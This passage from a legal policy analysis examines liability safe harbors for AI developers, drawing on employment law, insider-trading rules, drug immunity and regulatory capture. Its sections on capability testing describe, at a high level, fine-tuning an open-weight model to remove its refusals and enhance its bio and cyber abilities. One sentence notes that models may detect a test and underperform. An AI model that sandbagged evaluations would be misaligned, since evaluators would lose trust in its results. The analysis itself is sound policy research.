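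Weil thought the safeguards would substantially reduce the risks, but he worried about a developer that adopted them and caused a disaster anyway. The state attorney general would have to prove that the safety plan had not given reasonable assurance, so Weil expected laboratories to treat the safeguards as boxes to check. He also objected to the exemption, under which a developer that reasonably but wrongly concluded in good faith that its model lacked dangerous capabilities would not have violated the statute, however much harm followed.

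Part of this criticism applies to every rule based on fault, since ordinary negligence also excuses a reasonable mistake. SB 1047 was also more than a checklist, because "reasonable assurance" is an adequacy standard that a court could have applied by examining the developer's tests. Weil's stronger point is that when nobody knows what adequate safety work looks like, whoever has to prove that it was inadequate will usually lose. An affirmative defense that depended on adequate testing would instead require the developer to prove that its tests were good enough.

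A safe harbor with a publishing condition would be more lenient than the exemption Weil criticized, because it could excuse even an unreasonable mistake. If Alder publishes the required report but carelessly concludes in it that the model is harmless, it has still met the condition. A safe harbor also takes away claims that victims already have, whereas SB 1047 would have added duties to ordinary tort law.

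Like Charlie Bullock, Weil favored compulsory liability insurance, in his case for developers of hazardous systems. An insurer that may have to pay claims has its own reason to check whether a safety report is accurate. A safe harbor would weaken that reason because the insurer would have fewer claims to pay.

### Judges and employers' antidiscrimination policies

The best evidence on how judges treat such documents comes from employment law. After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers adopted antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, although no federal discrimination statute explicitly required any particular one. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these structures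 that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motive.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a later study of the same opinions, looked at who won. Trained law students recorded how each opinion treated 45 types of policy, office and practice. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. The paper's starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The company's policy told the employee to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court said that "any reasonable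 policy will do" and ruled for the company.

District court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Judges deferred to about as many structures as they examined.

Krieger and colleagues then compared outcomes, adjusting for the plaintiff's characteristics, the type of claim, the court and the year. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of at least a partial victory. An even chance would fall to about one in four. The drop was almost as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

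The study cannot establish whether deference caused these defeats or whether judges cited the policies to justify decisions they had already made. It argues that the second explanation probably does not account for the whole pattern, which was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. The pattern also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Another limit is that most discrimination complaints never lead to a written opinion.

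Judges could easily take the same shortcut with AI safety reports. A judge cannot tell from a report whether the tests were any good, and most judges probably know less about testing language models than about running a workplace. The employment judges drifted toward deference even though no statute made having a policy enough. A safe harbor conditioned on publication would give judges a statutory basis for treating the published document as enough.

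The comparison is weaker for large disasters. Hundreds of victims could attract experienced lawyers and expert witnesses, and Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout. A single patient suing Alder is more like the employees who lost. The study also gives some reason to think closer review would help, because employees were far more likely to win when judges examined a structure and found it inadequate.

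### Executives' trading plans

A rule for corporate executives is a closer legal comparison because it is an affirmative defense with conditions. Federal law forbids executives to trade their company's shares while they know important information that the public does not. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1, which protects executives who trade under a written plan that they adopted while unaware of any such information. A court can easily check when an executive adopted a plan but has much more difficulty establishing what the executive knew that day.

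In *Gaming the System* (2021), Larcker, Lynch and colleagues examined 20,595 plans that 10,123 executives used between January 2016 and May 2020. The rule then set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and trading. About 14 percent of plans began trading within 30 days, and 1 percent on the day of adoption. When the first sale came within 30 days, the company's shares trailed its industry by an average of 2.5 percent over the next six months. The average gap was 1.5 percent for waits of 30 to 60 days, and the pattern disappeared for longer waits.

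This pattern is consistent with some executives adopting plans because they already knew bad news was coming. Nearly half the plans covered only one trade, although the SEC had designed the rule for regular programs of buying or selling. Larcker and colleagues caution that their figures cannot show any particular sale was improper.

The abuse was also hard to detect. The SEC did not require executives to disclose their plans publicly. Executives mailed in 99 percent of the forms that recorded adoption dates, and the agency destroyed the paper copies after 90 days. The researchers had to buy their data from a company that scanned the forms.

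Other studies are more favorable to the rule. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) reviews research from both sides, including work that found insider selling during the pandemic was profitable only outside the plans. It also cites *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023), which found that sales under the older plans were generally less opportunistic than other insider sales. But Fich and colleagues also found more opportunism when chief executives sold a larger share of their company-related wealth, and signs that some benefited by selectively canceling plans. So the defense protected some abusers better than others, and many executives probably used it as the SEC had intended.

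The SEC (2022) tightened the conditions that December. Directors and officers must now certify that they are not aware of any important nonpublic information and are adopting the plan in good faith. The amendments also restrict overlapping plans, limit insiders to one single-trade plan every twelve months, and require companies to disclose their directors' and officers' plans each quarter.

The main change was a waiting period. According to the SEC fact sheet quoted in *Rule 10b5-1* (2022), a bulletin for corporate lawyers, directors and officers must wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to 120 days. Other insiders must wait 30 days, according to the SEC's *Strengthening Insider Trading Rules for Corporate Insiders*.

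Kim and colleagues found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adopting the plan fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Insiders also became less likely to sell under a plan before their company missed its earnings forecast, and share prices fell less after their sales. Executives who had probably abused the rule used plans less and did not trade more outside them, although their outside trades still looked opportunistic. But share prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies most affected by the rule change, and prices tended to rise after executives canceled plans, which suggests that some still cancel when they expect good news.

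The SEC changed several conditions at once, so the study cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Still, the waiting period shows that an easily checked condition can be more than a formality. Unlike a certificate of good faith, it works even against a dishonest executive, because much of what the executive knows will be public or out of date by the first trade.

A safe harbor for open-weight models could likewise require a developer to publish its test methods and results, give outside researchers access to the model, and wait 90 days before releasing the weights. A court could check the dates, and critics could challenge a weak report while the developer can still withhold the weights.

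AI regulators would find it harder than the SEC did to discover that their conditions were failing. Researchers could use share prices to look for abuse across tens of thousands of trades, and the SEC still took 22 years to add a waiting period. Serious harm from AI is rarer, and victims often cannot trace it to a particular model.

### What AI developers disclose now

AI companies already publish many of the documents that a safe harbor would require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their flagship models. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

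The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, though among the top scorers, revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The findings about testing are more relevant to a safe harbor than the totals are. Companies tended to report a wide range of evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to understand the methods or repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine their models before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Overlap matters because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it saw in training but answer the same request when it is reworded. These companies could already meet many conditions that require them to publish information or follow procedures,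 yet a court could not tell from their reports whether the tests were sound.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. This is conjecture about motives, but middling scores are what one would expect from companies that aimed only to pass. Because the RISE Act compares developers with their industry peers, these middling disclosures could become the legal standard.

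Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Open weights do make a poor safety report easier to expose, since anyone can download the model and run better tests, but by then other people also have copies.

The index measures transparency, not safety, and many of its questions concern matters such as data, labor and energy. A dangerous model could come with excellent documentation. None of these companies received immunity for publishing, so the scores reflect the quality of reports made without a safe harbor and cannot show how one would affect that quality.

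### Raising the minimum

Even a weak checklist can improve the conduct of the worst developers. A company that discloses almost nothing would need an employee to write down its tests and known limitations. The trading-plan reforms support this reply. Kim and colleagues found that opportunistic selling declined mainly at companies whose own policies had been weak.

But a government can raise minimum standards without taking away anyone's right to sue. The SEC improved executives' behavior by making an existing defense harder to obtain. The California and New York laws on safety frameworks and incident reports also set minimum standards without offering immunity in return. A safe harbor has to achieve more than these laws do to justify what victims lose.

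A voluntary safe harbor may also fail to reach the worst developers, since a company that refuses to make the required disclosures can stay out. That company remains liable under ordinary law, so its victims lose nothing, but the conditions do not improve its conduct.

### Liability for false reports

Supporters can also point out that publication creates a new legal risk, because a company that publishes a false report on its tests may face fraud claims. If Alder falsely wrote that it had tested whether its model would help with malicious software, the safe harbor would not protect it from a fraud claim if the law had an exception like the RISE Act's.

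This protects readers better than it protects bystanders. A plaintiff suing for fraud must usually show that she relied on the false statement. A hospital that bought a model because of its published accuracy might be able to show this, but the dialysis patient could not, because she had never heard of Alder's model. Government agencies and investors may have other remedies, but those would not necessarily compensate her.

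The threat of a fraud claim also encourages companies to write vaguely. Outsiders can test a statement like "The model refused 98 percent of our 500 requests for malicious code," but it is nearly impossible to disprove "We evaluated the model for cyber risks and found them acceptable." A cautious lawyer will prefer the second statement, and it would usually satisfy a publishing condition. Liability for misstatement therefore discourages lies but does little to make reports useful.

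The certification the SEC added in 2022 suggests one improvement. A safe harbor could require a named executive to certify specific facts, such as which tests the company ran and whether it left out any unfavorable results. In the hypothetical case, the executive might also have to certify that the report disclosed every known way to remove the model's refusals. If the patient's lawyers could obtain the engineer's memo, it would then show that the certificate was false.

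### Looking behind the document

An adequacy standard addresses box-checking most directly. If the safe harbor protects only developers whose testing was reasonable, the patient can argue that Alder's testing was not, and filing a report without substance would not protect Alder.

If a court had to decide whether Alder's tests were reasonable, the harbor would no longer provide the certainty it is meant to. The court would need much the same experts, documents and arguments as in an ordinary negligence trial. Alder could not know before release whether it qualified, and a small open-weight developer could still face years of litigation. The harbor would still help developers somewhat, because the court would judge only the testing and not the company's other decisions. But developers would gain less over present law the more carefully courts examined the tests.

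The statute's wording also would not guarantee that courts examined whether the tests were adequate. The judges in the employment studies were free to examine whether a company's policy worked, but often did not. A statute could reduce this problem by stating that a report's existence is not evidence of its quality, and by requiring judges to explain why they found the tests adequate.

Legislators could also add substantive requirements to the checklist, such as requiring a developer to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat its tests, disclose any overlap between the tests and its training data, and retest an open-weight model after deliberately training away its refusals. A court could verify each of these more easily than judge whether testing was "reasonable", and a developer could not meet them by reusing an old report. Such a list would preserve more certainty than a general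 adequacy standard, but it would cover only the weaknesses its drafters already knew how to test for.

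## Whether tests at release miss capabilities found later

Even demanding tests show only what a model can do when used in the ways people know at the time of testing. A safe harbor tied to those tests could keep protecting a developer long after the results are out of date.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If testers get a model to write working ransomware, they have shown that it can. If they fail, either the model can't do it or they haven't found a method that works. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

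A model's score on a dangerous task depends on the elicitation method, which is the mix of prompts, tools and training used. The model's real capability is the highest score that any possible method would produce. Testers try only some methods, so apart from random error their best score can't exceed the real capability and will often fall short of it. People discover new methods and keep the old ones, so the best score anyone can get from a published set of weights can rise over time but can't fall.

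The bound applies only to the task in the test. A model may do well on a written biology exam and still be of little help in a laboratory. Its score will also be too high if the questions were in its training data.

A test score can fall far short of what a model can do. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

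When ARC Prize set the model to low reasoning effort, the gap widened to 17.5 percent on the Standard harness against 98.0 percent on the Provider Adapter. The best run on the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness, so an outsider would not need a bigger budget to get the higher score.

The lower score was not a mistake, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. Scores on puzzle games are also weak evidence about a model's abilities in weapons or hacking. The result shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, but scores on tests of dangerous capabilities may depend on it less.

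Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar gap after publication. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff were puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. When they changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

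OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had good reason to look for the cause of a low one. A developer seeking liability protection wants its model to score low on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and it gains nothing by checking whether the harness caused the low score.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and refuse or perform worse as a result. Testers can reduce this problem by training the model on the dangerous task and rewarding correct answers, but only for the tasks they think to train on.

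### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to raise the lower bound before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they acted as attackers and made the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

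They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not decline much. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and material from experts, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology results show why testing only the released version can mislead. On a test requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of roughly 20 percent. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and anyone who downloads the weights can attempt both. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

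The hacking version barely improved. Its gains on the hardest puzzles were within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

The retrained models performed worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's servers. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

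This test was much harder than any of the three bills would have required. It still gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, because an outsider could later try methods that the test left out. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training data was small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results with software that divides a long job among several agents. They also did not combine gpt-oss with other models or restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

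OpenAI also justified the release partly on the grounds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. But the researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they could not tell how dangerous those might become with retraining. They warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. A safe harbor for any model "no more dangerous than those already available" would protect the developer of every model in that series.

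### A twelve-month timeline

Suppose Alder runs a test like OpenAI's on a new model, finds no serious hacking ability and publishes the weights. Nine months later, an outside group publishes training data and agent software that together let the model break into hospital networks. Alder reads the group's paper that week. Three months later, a criminal uses the group's method to shut down equipment at a hospital, and a patient suffers lasting injury.

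After month nine, Alder could still have warned hospitals, helped software companies fix the flaws and taken down its own download page. Whether a court would consider any of these steps depends on when the developer has to meet the safe harbor's condition.

| When the condition applies | Month 0: the model passes | Month 9: outsiders add the capability | Month 12: the patient sues |
|---|---|---|---|
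| At release | Alder qualifies | Nothing changes | Alder is protected |
| Continuously | Alder qualifies | Alder must retest the model or revise its documents | Alder is protected if it did so |
| At the time of injury | Alder qualifies | The certifier can withdraw its certificate | Alder is protected if the certificate is still in force |

Illinois SB 3444 comes closest to a condition that applies only at release, because a developer would qualify by publishing its protocol and report beforehand. BillTrack50's summary mentions one later event that would end the protection, a federal law or regulation with overlapping requirements. News that the model had become dangerous would not end it. The bill's exception for recklessness might apply if Alder ignored the month-nine paper, but Alder would reply that the criminal already had his copy, so nothing it did later could have stopped him. The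 bill does not cover the attacks on the hospital and the dialysis clinic, but it would cover this timeline if the outside group had instead made the model useful for chemical weapons and someone had used it to kill 100 people.

The RISE Act is the clearest example of a continuous condition. As introduced in the US Senate, it requires a developer to maintain its published documents "continuously". If the month-nine paper revealed a "new and material failure mode", Alder would only have to revise those documents by month ten. It could warn in its model card that the model can now break into hospitals, and keep its immunity unless it had been reckless. Alder might also argue that a new skill is not a failure mode, since the model was working better than before. The hospital attack falls outside this bill too, but the bill could protect Alder if a doctor relied on the model after outsiders had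 discovered that it misread a common scan.

The first version of California SB 813 required a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that certifiers would have had to set how long each certificate lasted, audit developers' practices after deployment as well as before, and decertify models that fell short. The attorney general could also have revoked a certifier's authority if new technology had made its methods obsolete, which is roughly what happens in month nine. SB 813 was the only one of the three bills under which a discovery about the model could have ended the protection before anyone was hurt. That protection could also have covered the hospital attack, if the certificate extended to the altered copy.

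But the certifier would have had only three months to act. If it had taken four, Alder would have kept its defense. The committee found no specific provision for how the attorney general would monitor certifiers. Under the law California finally enacted, a jury could simply hear that the audit took place a year before the injury and predated the new method.

If the condition applies at the time of injury, the developer of an open-weight model would lose its protection over copies it can't recall. That can look unfair, but losing a safe harbor does not make a developer liable. The patient would still have to prove that Alder had been careless, just as she would without a safe harbor.

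### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

For almost three decades, Michigan law determined a drug company's protection from liability at the time of sale. Before 1995, a jury could consider a company's compliance with government standards but did not have to treat it as decisive. Legislators then made compliance decisive for drugs. A manufacturer was not liable if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug, and if the drug and its label complied with that approval when the drug "left the control of the manufacturer or seller".

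*Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by the Michigan Senate's nonpartisan staff, says no other state gave drug companies such a blanket defense by statute. Supporters of Michigan's 1995 law argued that lawsuits discouraged research and raised insurance premiums.

The immunity did not protect a company that sold a drug after the FDA had withdrawn approval or that had bribed an FDA official. A fraud exception was supposed to cover companies that had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information, if the truth would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

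Federal judges disagreed about whether anyone could use Michigan's fraud exception. In *Buckman* (2001), a case from outside Michigan, the US Supreme Court held that people can't sue under state law for fraud on the FDA, because punishing such fraud is the agency's job. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan extended this reasoning to the exception, ruling that a patient could rely on it only if the FDA itself had found fraud.

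The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in 2006, in a case that Michigan residents had brought over the diabetes drug Rezulin. Judge Calabresi wrote that the patients were making ordinary injury claims, which states have always governed, and that Michigan was not trying to police fraud against a federal agency. The drug's makers appealed, and the Justice Department supported them in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*. The Supreme Court split evenly in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008) because the Chief Justice took no part. The tie left the appeals court's ruling in place but set no national rule, so a Michigan patient's rights still depended on which federal court heard the case.

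Rezulin's history resembles Alder's timeline. The FDA approved the drug in 1997, doctors then documented liver damage in patients, and the makers changed the label four times before withdrawing it in March 2000.

In a later case, Vicki Marsh and other patients sued Genentech, alleging that it had known of dangers from its psoriasis drug Raptiva and failed to send the FDA updated safety information. The FDA approved the drug in 2003, Marsh began taking it in 2004, and Genentech withdrew it in 2009 after reports of serious side effects, including a rare brain infection.

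In *Marsh v. Genentech, Inc.* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Marsh's suit. The judges thought Michigan's immunity statute was probably concerned with whether the drug and its label matched what the FDA had approved, and Marsh had not claimed that they differed. They added that, in any case, a failure to report was too close to fraud on the FDA for a state-law claim to survive. The case ended before either side could prove what Genentech had known. The judges acknowledged that without the immunity, Marsh could have sued over the inadequate warning, as a patient had done under Vermont law in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

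Supporters of repeal pointed to Michigan residents who could not share in a settlement over Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug that caused some male patients to grow breasts. They also cited the state attorney general's failed $20 million suit over the painkiller Vioxx. They argued that lawsuits inform the FDA about effects that nobody studied before approval. Opponents replied that the FDA's review was rigorous and continued after a drug went on sale. They suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that approved drugs were safe.

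*Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable*, from the Michigan governor's office, announced the repeal of the state's immunity for drug companies on December 7, 2023, and the repeal took effect the following February. The result was close to what the opponents had suggested. JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity* explains that a rebuttable presumption of non-liability remains, along with limits on non-economic damages. The repeal did not help people injured before it.

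Michigan's history is strong evidence that protection can outlast the facts that justified it, because the FDA's review is far more demanding than anything in the three AI bills. But it tells us little about how immunity affects safety, since drug companies sold the same products in 49 other states where patients could sue, so Michigan's immunity probably had little effect on how careful they were. A federal immunity like the RISE Act's would apply nationwide, leaving no state where the threat of lawsuits could still encourage the same care.

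The dispute over the fraud exception could also recur with AI. SB 3444 would have let a developer qualify for protection by signing an agreement with a federal agency. Suppose Alder signed one and then hid a bad test result from the agency. If Illinois had added a fraud exception, Alder could cite *Buckman* and argue that a state court may not decide whether it deceived a federal agency. The argument might fail, because the Court in *Buckman* relied on the FDA's extensive powers to punish fraud, and an AI agency might not have them.

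### What a developer could have foreseen

Defenders of safe harbors reply that negligence law also judges a developer by what it could have foreseen when it acted. If nobody could have predicted what outsiders would do in month nine, the patient would lose her claim over the release with or without a safe harbor. The safe harbor would only spare both sides a trial. They are right, so the objection cannot rest on unforeseeable discoveries.

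Many later discoveries are foreseeable in general terms, though. A plaintiff generally has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that attackers might retrain open-weight models and that better agent software could improve performance. A jury could decide that Alder should have expected someone to give its model hacking skills, even if no one could have described the method. A safe harbor that depends only on tests at release would prevent the jury from considering what Alder should have expected.

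Negligence law can also apply to what a company does after a sale. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a drug company had failed to update its label to reflect new information. Courts have not yet decided how far AI developers owe a similar duty. Such a duty would prevent less harm with open weights than with a hosted model, because Alder could do little more than warn people once it had released the weights.

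Alder can't correct an open-weight model after releasing it, so it has to take almost all of its precautions before release. The most important question in the patient's suit is therefore whether Alder acted reasonably in publishing the weights at all, given what outsiders might later do with them. Immunity based on a passed test would prevent the court from considering that question. The reply about foreseeability holds for open-weight models only when a careful developer would have released the model anyway.

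### Europe's defense for undiscoverable defects

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, but excuses some unknown dangers. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product went on the market or was still under the manufacturer's control. If even strict liability allows this defense, a safe harbor for unknown dangers may seem modest.

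But the European defense is much narrower. It depends on what science could have revealed, so a manufacturer can't rely on it merely by showing that its product passed a required test. National law may also deny the defense in some circumstances. The European Union's text preserves injured people's rights under national rules that don't depend on a defect, so a patient who lost because of the defense could still claim that the manufacturer was careless. Under an American immunity statute, she would have no claim left.

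The defense fits open-weight models badly because it depends on the manufacturer's control. If Alder ran the model on its own servers, it would still control the model in month nine, and a court could take the new discovery into account. If Alder had published the weights, it could argue that its control ended when it published them and that later discoveries don't matter. The patient might answer that Alder could still publish updates. If Alder won that argument, European law would be more lenient toward open-weight releases, even though they are harder to correct.

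DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, explains that a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market when it is modified. A court might therefore treat the month-nine version as a new product and judge it by what was known in month nine. But liability would probably fall on whoever modified it, and in Alder's case that could be an anonymous group or the criminal.

### Worst-case tests and safety margins

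A safe harbor could also require developers to test their models more like an attacker would. It might protect a developer only if the model stayed well below a danger threshold even after testers retrained it for harmful use. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a large company can run such a test before release.

How far below the threshold a model should be is much harder to say. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 50 percent on a hacking test, and Alder's retrained model scores 35 percent, leaving a margin of 15 points. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, none of the extra elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four points, so Alder's margin would have been ample. But OpenAI's two changed settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score, and a gain that large would have taken Alder's model to 60 percent. GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores differed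 by about 37 points. To allow for a gap that large, the legislature would have to exclude every model scoring above 13 percent.

These figures come from different models and very different tests, so they are not a sound basis for setting a real margin. They show how little evidence there is for any particular number. A narrow margin could fail as soon as someone wrote better software, and a wide one would deny protection to many models that never become dangerous.

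Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live hospital network would risk detection. Test rules would therefore have to specify which kind of attacker to assume.

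A university laboratory also can't afford to spend a million dollars trying to make its model dangerous, but a public testing center could do this work instead. Developers could also make weights harder to retrain, but testers would have to attack those defenses too.

Worst-case testing is still the best of these replies for open-weight models, because it deals with the danger while the developer can withhold the weights. But a safety margin is a guess about what other people will invent. If Alder guesses wrong, the copies remain in use, and immunity would leave the injured patient to bear the cost. A rebuttable presumption would let her argue that Alder should have known its margin was too small.

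## Whether industry captures the conditions

Someone has to decide how wide a safety margin should be, which tests count and who may check them. The people who know most about these questions work for AI developers, or recently did. Critics therefore expect developers to end up choosing the conditions for their own liability protection.

### What counts as capture

Companies lobby on almost every law that affects them, and some of what they tell legislators is true and useful. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy the result of capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it doesn't harm the public interest.

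The economist George Stigler published the classic statement of the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. A regulation may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies organize and the public doesn't. Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, often to keep out competitors. He also thought economists should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects.

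Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that a rule's benefit to a company does not prove capture, because the company may not have caused the rule. Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss respond that the letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, their test requires evidence that regulators abandoned the public interest at industry's behest. They admit that probably no known case meets it without dispute.

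*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, distinguishes weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss caused by industry influence, are still above zero (or whatever minimum makes a regulation worth having), and strong if they are below it. Only strong capture justifies abolishing the regulation, and Moss and Carpenter suspect it is rare.

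Industry influence can make a regulation worse than having no law, and a safe harbor reaches that point sooner than an ordinary regulation. Suppose a testing law prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs developers $20 million. Industry influence would have to destroy more than $80 million of the benefit before the public would be better off without the law. If the law also grants immunity, and developers' weaker fear of lawsuits leads to $60 million of extra harm, the net benefit falls to $20 million. Influence would then only have to destroy more than $20 million of the benefit. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a safe harbor gives up some of the protection that lawsuits already provide.

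Moss and Carpenter think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors. A safe harbor could serve either aim. Conditions that are easy to meet would protect every developer, while conditions that are expensive to meet might protect only large companies and leave a university laboratory that publishes open weights exposed to lawsuits.

### Evidence from AI policy

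Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Companies did this, for example, by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selecting information in nine. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

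Yet most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. Most feared that capture might lead to weak rules or none in the future. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before legislators introduced any of the three bills. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

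In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, many of them involving claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". The count suggests that attempts at influence are common, but it does not satisfy Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company can make such a claim without changing any official's decision.

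### How industry could shape the conditions

The most direct way for industry to capture the conditions is to lobby for weak ones or for an exemption. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another expert described attempts to widen the act's exemption for open-source models. Such an exemption may be good policy, since small developers can find compliance hard, but the companies that would benefit have the strongest reason to exaggerate the case for it.

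Companies can also help write the technical standards that a law later adopts. TechNet preferred established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, to SB 813's certifiers, and these bodies have experience that a new certifier would lack. But experts told Wei and colleagues that companies have more resources for standards work than other participants, and that auditors and standards bodies can also be captured.

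A law can also turn current industry practice into the legal benchmark. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because they would avoid new compliance costs while competitors had to catch up. The RISE Act would do this by comparing a developer's model card with those of its "industry peers". Companies would then set the standard through their own practices, without having to influence a regulator.

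Ordinary negligence law doesn't let an industry set its own standard in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The RISE Act's comparison with peers would largely take that decision away from courts.

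Illinois SB 3444 would go further by letting each developer choose its own risk thresholds and write the safety protocol that helps it qualify for protection. The protocols would resemble policies that companies have already adopted voluntarily, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Some experts worried in 2024 that such policies would set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and a company's own policy may well be stricter than any law. But SB 3444 would give a developer with lax thresholds the same protection as one with strict ones.

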